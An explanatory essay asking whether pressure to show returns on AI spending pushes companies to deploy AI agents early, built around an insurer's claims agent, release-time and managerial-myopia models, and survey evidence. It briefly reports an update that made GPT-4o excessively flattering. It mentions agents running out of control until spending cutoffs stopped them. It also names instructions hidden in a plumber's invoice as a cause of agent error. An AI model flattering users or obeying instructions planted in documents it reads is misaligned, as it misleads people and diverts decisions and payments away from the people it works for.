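# Does Financial Pressure to Show AI Returns Push Companies to Deploy Agents Too Early?

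## AI spending, AI agents and who is under pressure

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending a payment or changing a program's code. When a chatbot drafts a letter, an employee is left to read it before anything happens, whereas an agent can send the letter itself. This difference matters most in core processes, meaning work whose failure would directly harm customers, lose money, breach legal duties or disrupt operations.

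An insurer might use an agent to handle home insurance claims. A customer reports a burst pipe and uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice. The agent extracts the date, cause and amount from the claim, then checks whether the policy was in force that day, whether it covers water damage, and what deductible and limit apply. Finally, it either instructs the payment system to pay or refuses the claim and writes to the customer. If the agent misreads the amount, the insurer might pay $4,000 on a $400 invoice. It might also misapply the policy and wrongly refuse the claim, leaving a family without money to repair a ruined kitchen and the insurer in breach of its contract. Human adjusters make such mistakes too, but a fault in the agent can recur in every similar claim until somebody notices.

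How much damage an agent's errors cause depends on its reliability and on oversight. Reliability is how consistently the agent does the task correctly across repeated runs, changed conditions and unusual cases. Oversight is the people, limits, logs and stop procedures that catch or contain its errors. The insurer can also give the agent authority in stages. The agent might at first only recommend decisions to an adjuster, then pay small claims unaided, then larger ones. The worry is that the insurer will take these steps too early because it needs to show results from its AI spending.

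### What the suppliers are spending

Most of the money at stake in the AI boom is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, but that total also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

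Commitments for later years are even larger. In *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that, by Bloomberg's count, the same four companies plus Oracle have committed about $1.3 trillion to leases that have yet to begin and $1.9 trillion to other orders. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of the total and Meta for more than $800 billion. The total is rough because it mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years, the companies report their figures differently, and some of the money is unrelated to data centers.

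In the third quarter, three of the four companies spent more on capital expenditure than their operations brought in, so their free cash flow was negative. The table shows the guidance that Fitzgerald compiled alongside the cash flow and cloud figures that the Chinese business reporter 王 (2026) gathered in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter 2026 | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
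|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | does not apply |

Free cash flow at Amazon and Alphabet has fallen quickly. Amazon reported a free cash outflow of $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June (Amazon, 2026). Three months later, it reported a twelve-month outflow of $42.4 billion, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier, and attributed the extra spending primarily to AI (Amazon, 2026). Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter, according to Kataria's *Alphabet postQ* (2026). In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's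 free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). The rating agency S&P expects free operating cash flow across six of the largest AI builders to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, 王 reported.

None of these companies is close to running out of money. Meta holds more than $82 billion in cash and securities. One-off items also distort the quarter. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and bought inventory for the chip systems it now sells. Companies pay for data centers up front and earn the money back over years, so a negative quarter may reflect only the timing.

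However, suppliers have a limited time to earn back what they spend on equipment. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. If newer chips make the servers obsolete sooner, it will have less time to recover the money. Even a supplier with patient shareholders therefore has reason to want customers soon.

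Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) put Google Cloud's quarterly revenue at $30.7 billion and its operating income at $11.1 billion, about three times what it was a year before. Revenue growth had been 82% in the previous quarter, which Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, credited to demand for AI infrastructure and services. But cloud revenue is weak evidence of whether ordinary businesses profit from AI. Part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling hardware, and Amazon's new cloud agreements announced in October include ones with OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle, which themselves sell or build AI.

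### What adopters report earning

A supplier is a company that builds or sells AI models, agents or computing capacity. An adopter uses agents in its own operations. Suppliers such as Amazon and Alphabet, which own data centers, make most of the capital expenditure, but most core processes belong to adopters. An insurer, for example, can use agents in its claims department without building anything. It pays by subscription or by the token, the small unit of text by which suppliers meter use, and books the bill as an operating cost.

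The best recent evidence on what adopters get for that spending is *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. In it, 37% of respondents attributed any effect on their company's operating profit to AI, about the same share as the year before. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant. By contrast, 80% of individual workers said that AI had made them more productive.

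Over the same year, the share of companies scaling agents in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% among those with more than $1 billion in revenue and stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Because one part of the business is enough to count, the 40% doesn't measure how many large companies run core processes on agents. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Outside the small group with large profit gains, about 10% of respondents or fewer reported scaling them in any given function.

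These are self-reports, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. The 37% may also be too low, because a company that does not measure the effect of AI is unlikely to report one, and companies with large gains were twice as likely as others to have a defined process for measuring it. Respondents who saw no effect on company-wide profit still reported savings in particular functions, including service operations, which would most naturally include claims handling. More use with a flat effect on profit is therefore what one would expect if companies were deploying agents too soon, but also if the benefits were real and slow to arrive.

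AI suppliers need the companies adopting AI to get better results from it. In *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?*, Vellante (2026) described the AI build-out as a bet on what businesses will eventually pay for intelligence, and asked what would have to happen inside ordinary companies for their AI investments to pay for themselves.

### How pressure could travel from a data center to a claims desk

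The pressure starts with the AI suppliers' investors. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after it reported revenue and adjusted earnings above Wall Street's estimates, raised the bottom of its spending range and declined to give guidance for 2027. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, read the fall as a sign that investors were growing wary of data center spending. Amazon fell about 7% in after-hours trading and Alphabet more than 12% in a day, although weak advertising revenue contributed to Alphabet's fall. Microsoft was spending on a similar scale, but investors received its results well because cloud growth and cash flow beat expectations. Investors seem to object more to spending without visible revenue to match than to spending itself.

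Suppliers respond by promising growth that only their customers can deliver. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald quoted him as expecting demand to strengthen "as more AI workloads move into production". An agent that handles every new claim uses far more tokens than a trial on 200 old claims. The supplier's revenue therefore depends on the insurer moving from a trial to full use, which is the step the insurer should take most carefully.

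The product announcements fit this. Amazon has released a preview of a managed service that it says makes it faster for companies to build and deploy "production-ready AI agents". It also previewed a tool that restricts what an agent may do, so suppliers are selling oversight as well as speed. Suppliers can also add AI to products that customers already have, and Microsoft sells AI through its enterprise software as well as its cloud. If our insurer's claims software starts to include an agent, nobody has to propose buying one, and the review that a separate purchase would have prompted may never happen.

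Companies that adopt AI still have to pay for it, and their boards ask what it earns. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the McKinsey survey, said finance chiefs and chief AI officers increasingly talk about the return on AI because token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen. *AI isn't having much of an effect on company profits* (Hale, 2026) also links AI's small effect on profits to closer scrutiny of AI budgets.

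A board that is unhappy with its returns on AI can spend less. One in five respondents to the McKinsey survey said that operating costs had limited their company's use of AI, and Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms*, reported a warning that mainstream American companies were pulling back. But 60 percent of the survey's respondents expected their companies to invest more over the next year. Respondents in insurance were among the most likely to expect this, though only 42 of them answered the question.

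If the board does not cut the budget, managers have to produce a return, and a deployment target is an obvious tool. Suppose the head of claims promises that the agent will settle 40% of claims without human help by December. Settled claims are easy to count every week, but wrongful refusals come to light slowly, through complaints, audits and lawsuits, and some customers never complain. A manager who is behind in November can reach the target by improving the agent or by raising the amount it can pay without an adjuster's approval.

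Some of the management practices that McKinsey associates with high returns could push companies to deploy agents too early, such as counting employees' use of AI in performance reviews and setting up an office with the authority to speed up AI projects and remove bottlenecks. In a claims department, a bottleneck might be needless paperwork or the last person who checks a payment before it goes out. McKinsey's list also includes deciding how and when a human must check the AI's output, so a company that followed all of it would not necessarily be reckless.

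The evidence of pressure is much firmer for suppliers such as Amazon than for adopters such as insurers, because share prices, spending plans and sales forecasts are public, whereas an insurer's internal targets usually are not. The pressure may also be weaker for adopters. Only 28% of McKinsey's respondents said that AI took more than a tenth of their company's technology budget, so shareholders are unlikely to worry as much about an insurer's AI spending as about Amazon's. But adopters' own investors may want to hear about AI regardless of what suppliers are selling.

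### When supplier and adopter are the same company

The chain from investor pressure to deployment is much shorter when one company both builds AI and uses it to run its own business. Meta is close to a pure example. It accounts for a little under a fifth of the four companies' planned spending in 2026, and its return so far has come mainly from more efficient advertising rather than from selling computing capacity. Investor pressure can affect Meta's operations without passing through an outside customer, because the executives who must justify the data centers also decide how fast the business adopts AI.

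Suppliers that sell agents to others have an additional motive to use them internally, because doing so can help show customers that the product works. A company that sells a coding agent can tell customers that the agent already changes the software its own business depends on, and visibly cutting back would embarrass it and reduce sales. Agents are also furthest along in software engineering, where technology companies reported using them much more often than companies in other industries did. But a company that sells an agent knows it better than any customer could, can repair it directly, and bears the consequences of many of its failures. Its early use may therefore be better informed than an insurer's would be.

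### The question and the main answers

The question is whether the demand for returns leads companies to put agents into core processes before the agents are reliable enough and supervised well enough. One view is that it does, because investors see revenue and savings long before they see errors. Skeptics expect pressure to produce mostly talk about AI, along with tighter budgets and more caution about real deployments. Others think investors matter little, and that companies move early because competitors do, because they want to cut costs, or because they have correctly judged that the agent is ready. To choose among these answers, we need to establish separately whether a deployment was premature and whether financial pressure caused it. Our insurer could let its agent pay claims too soon without any pressure from investors, or it could be under heavy pressure and still deploy the agent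 at the right time.

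## When a deployment is premature, and when pressure is to blame

A deployment is premature if a company puts an agent to work before the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, including harms to outsiders such as customers. The usual alternative is to deploy later, so the company should compare the harm from waiting with the harm from failure. If the insurer tests its claims agent for another month before deploying it, it pays adjusters for work the agent could have done, and some customers wait longer for their money, but it finds and fixes some errors before they affect anybody. Deploying without that month of testing was premature if the testing would have prevented more harm than the delay would have caused. It is fair to judge this by what the insurer knew when it decided, or could reasonably have found out.

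An agent that still makes mistakes can be ready to deploy, because waiting also does harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes this case for driverless cars. If cars 10% safer than the average human driver had gone on sale in 2020 and then improved, they would have saved an estimated 1.1 million American lives by 2070. Holding them back until 2040, when they would be nearly perfect, would have saved an estimated 580,000. These are two of 500 scenarios, and they assume a car that is already better than the driver it replaces. Nidhi Kalra, a RAND researcher who worked on the study, also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right moment lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a robotics start-up and had worked on Google's driverless car.) For the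 insurer, the right comparison is with its adjusters, but it has to find out whether the agent is better than they are.

Readiness also depends on who checks the agent's work. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assess whether an agent and its human reviewers together reach a set level of reliability at a tolerable cost. By this standard, 80% accuracy alone does not show that an agent is ready, because the company must also be able to identify the other 20% of cases and send them to a person. In a trial on 750 audits of patient records, two AI systems working alone were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other. If the insurer lets its agent pay claims unaided instead of only recommending decisions, that is a new deployment, which can be premature even if the first was not.

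### Why an early failure does not prove it

If the agent wrongly refuses a claim in its first week, the decision to deploy it may still have been good, because even a well-timed deployment produces some errors. But people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described medical decisions to 20 students, including a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated a physician's decision to operate lower when the patient died, although the odds were the same. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a large gap between ratings of decisions with good and bad outcomes, of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The bias persisted among participants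 who said outcomes should not count.

A failure is still some evidence that a company deployed too early. Baron and Hershey note that a bad outcome can fairly lower our opinion of a decision when we do not know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has reason to hide it. Outsiders usually do not know what a company knew about its AI agents because they have not seen its test results, so a failure gives them good reason to ask for those results. An absence of failures does not prove that the decision was sound either, since a company that deployed recklessly may have been lucky.

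### A model of when to release

Software engineers have studied this trade-off for decades. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, credit Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto with first solving it, in a paper of 1980. Their model assumes that a program has *a* faults that endless testing would find, and that testers find the remaining faults at a constant rate *b*. The expected number found by week *t* is

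m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Testers find many faults at first and fewer later, because fewer are left. A fault costs c1 if testers find it and a larger sum, c2, if it surfaces in use. Each week of testing costs c3, and Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, note that c3 can include the cost of delivering late. If the company releases the program in week T and stops using it in week L, its total expected cost is

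C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·[m(L) − m(T)] + c3·T

One more week of testing adds c3 to the bill. It also catches some faults that would otherwise have surfaced in use, saving c2 − c1 on each. In week T, testers are finding faults at a rate of ab·e^(−bT) per week, so the total is lowest when

ab·e^(−bT)·(c2 − c1) = c3

Solving for T gives the best release time:

T* = (1/b)·ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]

Another week of testing saves more than it costs only before T*. If delay is so expensive that c3 exceeds ab(c2 − c1), testing always costs more than it saves, and the company should release at once.

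Suppose, using invented numbers, that the claims agent has 100 faults and b is 0.1 per week. Each fault costs $50,000 more in use than in testing, and each week of delay also costs $50,000. At first, testers find faults at a rate of ten a week, which saves $500,000 a week at a cost of $50,000. Once only ten faults are left, they find one a week, and the saving just covers the cost. According to the formula, this happens after ln(10)/0.1, or about 23, weeks. The insurer should then deploy the agent, even though about ten faults will surface in use.

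The table shows what happens if delay costs twice as much, or if customers and other outsiders bear half of the extra $50,000 that a fault costs in use.

| Case | Weekly cost of delay to the insurer | Extra cost to the insurer of a fault in use | Release time that is cheapest for the insurer | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $50,000 | $50,000 | 23 weeks | 10 |
| Delay costs twice as much | $100,000 | $50,000 | 16 weeks | 20 |
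| Outsiders bear half the difference | $50,000 | $25,000 | 16 weeks | 20 |

The last two rows give the same date because only the ratio of the two costs matters. Halving the insurer's cost per fault has the same effect on the date as doubling its cost per week.

### Which costs of delay count

Deploying at 16 weeks instead of 23 avoids about seven weeks of delay but leaves ten more faults, which cost $500,000. If each week of delay really costs $100,000, the time saved is worth about $693,000, and the insurer is right to deploy at 16 weeks. The cost is real if delay leaves somebody worse off whatever the company reports to its investors, for example because the insurer is paying for work the agent could do more cheaply, customers are waiting for repairs, or business is going to a faster rival.

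Now suppose a week of delay costs only $50,000, but the head of claims acts as if it cost $100,000, because the chief executive wants good news for the next earnings report and bonuses depend on it. This is managerial myopia, which means favoring the current share price or earnings over long-term value. The insurer again deploys at 16 weeks, but the seven weeks it gains are worth only about $347,000, so financial pressure has caused a premature deployment that wastes about $153,000.

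Real and imagined costs are not always this easy to tell apart. A fall in the share price does not by itself make claims handling more expensive, but a company selling new stock to pay for data centers, as Alphabet did in the third quarter, raises less money when its price is low. A lender may also refuse to renew a loan if it sees no return. A demand for returns can therefore create a real cost of delay, and deploying earlier in response may be reasonable.

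A company can also deploy too early without any pressure from investors. When outsiders bear half the difference, the insurer gains about $97,000 by deploying at 16 weeks, while its customers lose $250,000. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar problem among AI developers, who make testing and release decisions that are not the best for society because they do not fully account for the harm to others. Their model also assumes that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the public, which can lead to early release even without investor pressure.

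However, a release that harms outsiders is not necessarily too early. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) studied ordinary software, which a vendor has reason to sell with bugs because one patch can later repair every copy. Even so, they concluded that a monopolist would release software later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society. Their reasoning carries over best to errors that the insurer can undo, such as an overpayment it can recover. It applies less well to wrongly refused claims, because a patch can prevent the next refusal but can't make up for the months a family has already spent without a kitchen.

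An observer who knows only that the insurer deployed at 16 weeks cannot tell whether the decision was sound, myopic or careless of customers.

### Where the model fits agents badly

Goel and Okumoto's model treats faults as a fixed list that testers work through. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), it assumes that the chance of finding any given fault stays constant over time and that testers remove each fault instantly and perfectly. But an agent's errors are probabilistic, so it may pay one claim and refuse an identical one. A successful test run therefore does not show that a fault is gone, and new instructions that prevent one error may introduce another. The formula also assigns the same cost to every fault, although misreading one invoice costs far less than sending customers' bank details to a criminal.

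Suppliers also replace the models that agents run on. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although each change had looked beneficial on its own (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). After such an update, the insurer may face a new and unknown number of faults. Rapid progress in models can also be a reason to run a pilot now and deploy fully later, if a system installed today would benefit little from that progress, as Tewari (2026) shows in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*.

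The task also changes over time. A storm brings claims unlike those in the tests, the insurer rewrites its policies, and fraudsters learn what the agent will accept. An agent with ten faults in June could have thirty in October even if nobody changed its code.

Even for ordinary software, nobody knows *a* and *b* in advance. Nagaraju and Fiondella replayed the records of a software project with 397 known faults, updating their estimates as the faults came in. Releasing as soon as the formula showed that the best date had passed would have cost about 21% more than the true minimum. Waiting for 20 more updates would have cut the excess to about 5%. This is only one dataset, but it shows how a manager could release too early in good faith.

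For these reasons, the insurer cannot use the formula to choose the week to deploy its agent. The formula shows only that a higher cost of delay leads to earlier release, which holds even if the list of faults changes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI releases, also finds that the best waiting period before release is shorter when delay is more expensive, but longer when the new model is a bigger advance.

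### Four questions before blaming financial pressure

Since the date of a deployment cannot reveal the motive behind it, blaming financial pressure for a failure requires evidence from inside the company. Four questions help to organize it:

1. Did the agent cause the failure?
2. Was there a readiness standard, or a warning that the agent was not ready?
3. Did the company deploy without a standard, or override the standard or warning it had?
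4. Do records tie that choice to demands for returns rather than to another motive?

The first three bear on whether the deployment was premature, and the last on whether financial pressure was to blame.

Suppose in November the agent refuses 300 burst-pipe claims that the insurer should have paid. The agent may not be at fault, because an employee could have entered the wrong policy limits. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as faulty tools or malicious text; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and details of its tools. Public incident databases lack much of this information. Investigators can also usefully ask whether an adjuster with the same file would have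 made the same mistake. Wrong policy limits would mislead an adjuster too, but instructions to the agent hidden in a plumber's invoice probably would not.

A readiness standard is most useful as evidence if the company wrote it down before deployment, because critics can always invent one afterwards. The insurer might have required the agent and its reviewers to get 98% of decisions right on claims it had not used to develop the system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) offers a checklist for core business processes, which includes whether the company records the agent's steps and has identified the most likely failures in its field. A warning can be less formal, such as an adjuster's email saying that the agent keeps misreading water damage exclusions.

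If the insurer met a sensible standard and had no warning, the refusals may be bad luck or a problem that reasonable testing would have missed. If it had no standard, it was careless, but the agent might still have been ready. The case against the insurer is stronger if its own tests showed 94% and an executive approved the deployment anyway. Even then, the executive might have had a good reason, such as adjusters getting only 90% right and customers waiting months for an answer.

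The executive's message could reveal the motive. If the executive wrote that the agent had to go live because the board had promised investors a return on its AI spending by December, that would tie the decision to financial pressure. If the executive instead cited a rival that was already paying claims within an hour, the deployment would be just as premature, but competition would be the better explanation. A launch shortly before an earnings report is weak evidence of financial pressure at most, since large companies report every quarter and many launches will fall near a report by chance.

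Investigators may have to look beyond the agent to find such evidence. The categories that Ezell and colleagues propose cover the agent and its surroundings. The aviation scheme they cite, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, also includes causes of accidents in supervision and in the organization as a whole. A bonus plan or a promise to investors belongs at the organizational level.

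The four questions require strong evidence, and companies rarely publish the emails and board minutes that would provide it. The test also applies only after a failure, so it misses companies that gave in to pressure but were lucky. The number of proven cases is therefore a minimum. If the evidence shows that a company overrode its own standard without good reason, but doesn't show why, then the deployment was premature and the motive is unknown.

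## The view that investor pressure puts agents to work too early

People who blame investors argue that an agent's gains show up before most of its harm. A manager who must show a return this year will therefore tend to deploy too early, even if the manager is competent and honest and knows exactly how good the agent is.

Brett Goldstein (2026), a Vanderbilt University professor and former chief information officer of Chicago, made this case to company directors in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*. He wrote that for 18 months "the only question from above has been how much AI". Boards pushed their technology teams to deploy chatbots and AI workflows, and probably graded technology chiefs on adoption. "Speed was the instruction, and speed is what you got," he told directors, adding that the rush left disorder in their systems and code that perhaps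 nobody had checked for security. Spending on stability gets lower priority because its return is an outage that never happens. Goldstein does not want companies to give up agents, but he wants them to invest as much in stability and security, and to have a person who understands the system approve whatever goes into production.

His evidence is weaker than his argument. He wrote after several large outages, but the organizations attributed them to routine work such as a router installation, and he does not show that agents played any part. He also assumes, without documenting it, that AI adoption counts in performance reviews. He does cite a KPMG survey in which 62% of American technology leaders said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security. The survey supports the point about speed, but a board that keeps asking how much AI the company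 uses may be worried about a rival rather than its shareholders.

Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, makes a more direct link to investors. He argued in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that managers who have spent heavily on AI face pressure to show a strong financial return, and that cutting staff is a quick way to produce one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues more broadly, about AI risks of every kind, that racing creates pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing and that companies accept known risks when profits are at stake.

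### Stein's model of managerial myopia

Investors know that managers have these incentives and can allow for them. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Jeremy Stein, 1989) showed that managers may still sacrifice long-term value.

In his model, a company's natural earnings in year *t*, before any manipulation, are

n(t) = z(t) + v(t)

Here *z* is the lasting strength of the business, which drifts from year to year, and *v* is one-off luck. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors use earnings to estimate *z*. Managers can raise this year's earnings by an amount *b*, at a cost of c(b) next year. Reported earnings are therefore

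e(t) = n(t) + b(t) − c(b(t−1))

Stein calls this borrowing from next year's earnings. The first dollar borrowed costs 1 + *r* next year, where *r* is the return shareholders require. Each further dollar costs more, because managers give up their least valuable projects first and then better ones. The company is worth most when managers borrow nothing, but investors cannot see how much managers borrow.

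Managers care about today's share price, P(t), because they expect to sell a fraction π of their shares this year and keep the rest. They choose *b* to maximize

e(t) + π·P(t) + (1 − π)·e(t+1)/(1 + r)

One more borrowed dollar adds a dollar to this year's earnings. It also raises the share price, because investors attribute a fraction α of any change in earnings to lasting strength, and a lasting dollar a year is worth 1/r today. Against this, managers bear their share of next year's cost. They stop borrowing when the cost of the last dollar, c′(b), reaches

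c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)]·[1 + πα/r]

If π is zero, c′(b) equals 1 + r and managers borrow nothing. The table applies the formula with r at 10% and invented values for π and α.

| Fraction of shares managers sell now (π) | Weight investors put on current earnings (α) | Next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | $1.10 |
| 10% | 0.3 | $1.59 |
| 20% | 0.3 | $2.20 |
| 10% | 0.6 | $1.96 |

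Investors in the model expect all this and price the shares correctly. Suppose they know that managers borrow $5 million a year. A manager who stopped would report $5 million less this year, and investors, still assuming the usual borrowing, would take the shortfall as a sign of a weaker business. With *r* at 10% and α at 0.3, they would value the company at $15 million less. If investors expected no borrowing, a manager could raise the share price by starting to borrow. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma: everybody would be better off without the borrowing, but no single manager gains by stopping.

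The fraction π can represent shares that managers choose to sell, but Stein also interprets it as the chance of a takeover, or as the company's need to issue new stock because it lacks the cash to fund its investments. His model therefore implies that a company selling stock to pay for data centers will borrow more from future earnings than a similar company with enough cash.

### Skipped testing as borrowing

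Stein's examples of hidden investment include extra attention to clients and low prices that win market share. Testing an agent is much like these, because the insurer pays for it now, among its other operating expenses, and investors cannot distinguish the spending from waste. If the insurer skips a week of testing, it reports lower costs and an earlier launch, but it later bears the cost of mistaken payments, complaints and lawsuits.

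The head of claims deployed the agent in week 16 instead of week 23. One more week of testing would have cost $50,000 and caught about two faults, each of which cost $50,000 more once the agent was in use. Skipping that week saved the insurer $50,000 but cost it $100,000 later, or $2 for every dollar borrowed. That ratio is close to the one in the last row of the table, where managers sell only a tenth of their shares.

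The model also implies that a company can spend record sums on data centers and still skimp on testing. Stein noted that managers are least likely to cut investments that appear clearly in the accounts, such as plant and equipment.

But the model implies premature deployment only where deploying agents improves a number that investors watch, which could be earnings or the share of claims an agent settles. A manager who cared only about this year's earnings might instead cancel the AI project and save the whole budget. Investors watch different numbers at different companies. Stein argued that current earnings reveal little about a start-up whose main product does not exist yet, so pressure to inflate them should be weaker there than at a mature company such as an insurer. Investors in an AI start-up may watch growth in usage instead, which would give its managers a reason to inflate usage.

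### Careers and promised savings

Investor pressure affects deployment through careers, budgets and targets inside the company. According to the opinion article *Why bold, cautious CEOs are both getting AI wrong* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), a chief executive can lose the board's confidence over AI either through a rushed rollout that fails in public or by doing nothing quarter after quarter while competitors move ahead. *The fallout from AI is being felt further across the business* (Hale, 2026) reports that companies blame technology chiefs for AI incidents, which gives them a reason for caution too. Fear for their jobs therefore pushes executives toward both haste and caution, but it favors early deployment if inaction is easier to notice than failure. A board can see at every meeting that no agent is live, whereas a failure may never happen, or may happen only after the executive has left.

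Executives' bonus contracts would help settle whether this view is right. It would gain support if executives who are rewarded for AI launches or savings, with no deduction for errors, deployed agents with worse test results than the agents deployed by executives on other contracts.

Budgets can have a similar effect. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reports research by the advisory firm Gartner on businesses with at least $250 million in revenue. Of these, 54% planned to fund AI through cost cutting and reductions in sales and administrative staff, while only 4% were drawing on savings from AI they already had. If the insurer's budget for next year assumes that an agent will replace 50 adjusters in January, a three-month delay creates a shortfall that somebody has to explain. Such delays are likely, because executives in Deloitte's 2025 study *AI ROI* typically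 reported waiting two to four years for a satisfactory return. Not every company has this problem, since 46% in the Gartner research had found new money for AI. Strong evidence of budget pressure would be a company that counted the savings before the agent had passed its tests, then launched it on the budgeted date although it still fell short.

### Staff cuts made in anticipation

Some companies go further and cut staff before the agent can do the work. Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) describes a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Only 2% of their organizations had made large staff cuts tied to AI they had implemented, but nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future gains. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*,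 60% had reduced headcount in anticipation, which is the source of the "thirty times" in the first title.

That ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares anticipatory cuts of any size, including planned ones, with large cuts only. Published accounts of the survey also disagree. Bacudo (2026), in *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*, put the share of organizations that had reduced or frozen hiring at almost 60%. The survey is also not mainly about agents, which only 2% of organizations named as their most valuable kind of AI, according to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven't Realized Yet*.

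Other surveys point to a smaller effect. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to the firm's annual survey in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount, but only 14% said a year later that it had. Most executives had not cut staff in anticipation of AI's effects. Yet many large companies do seem to cut before they see results. In a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 80% reported workforce reductions, and the reductions were not associated with higher returns (Angelo, 2026).

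Anticipatory cuts make it harmful for the agent to be late. Delay did no real harm when the chief executive promised savings, but once the insurer has let its adjusters go, claims pile up every week that the agent stays in testing. Deploying a mediocre agent may by then be the least bad choice. The cuts also remove the people who would have checked the agent's decisions.

Ma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about shareholders. They studied hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. Announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts rose together, and some companies cut staff first to free money for AI. Share prices barely moved on average when companies announced the layoffs, although they jumped at a few, such as the payments company Block. Managers who cut jobs to please investors were therefore mostly disappointed.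 This neither supports nor refutes Stein, in whose account managers also keep borrowing without fooling anybody. Companies may also name AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

Dates would be good evidence. If the adjusters left before the agent's test results came in, and the agent took over their cases while still below the insurer's own standard, the cuts probably forced the launch. Records would still have to show that the insurer made the cuts because of investors.

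### Usage targets for employees

In early 2026, large technology companies began ranking employees by how many tokens they used, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing. *The Pulse* (Gergely), a newsletter for software engineers, reported that Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. A Microsoft engineer admitted asking AI to build features nobody wanted, to avoid appearing to use it too little. *That doesn't sound very healthy* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amazon employees ran trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard, although the company had told them usage would not affect their performance reviews.

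Most of this is waste rather than premature deployment, because the unwanted features never reach a customer. The danger comes when employees use AI on real work to meet the target. Conaway (2026) warned in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* that developers rewarded for output may accept poor AI-written code without rigorous review. One Meta developer told Gergely that careless use of AI to write code seemed to have caused some outages. Employees may also lack instructions about when to rely on AI. Fore (2026), in *$250 billion SAP surveyed over 4,000 workers and managers*, reported that about half of staff in the software company's survey of 4,016 workers and managers had received no guidance from their superiors.

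There is a reasonable case for such targets. Conaway noted that about 30% of developers trust AI output little or not at all, and a leaderboard can get them to try it. Shopify, which ran an early leaderboard, asks its heaviest users what they are building and cuts off access when spending spikes. These cutoffs have caught agents running out of control. But Meta and Amazon have withdrawn their leaderboards, according to the engineering publication LeadDev, and Duolingo has backtracked on judging employees by their AI use, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff.

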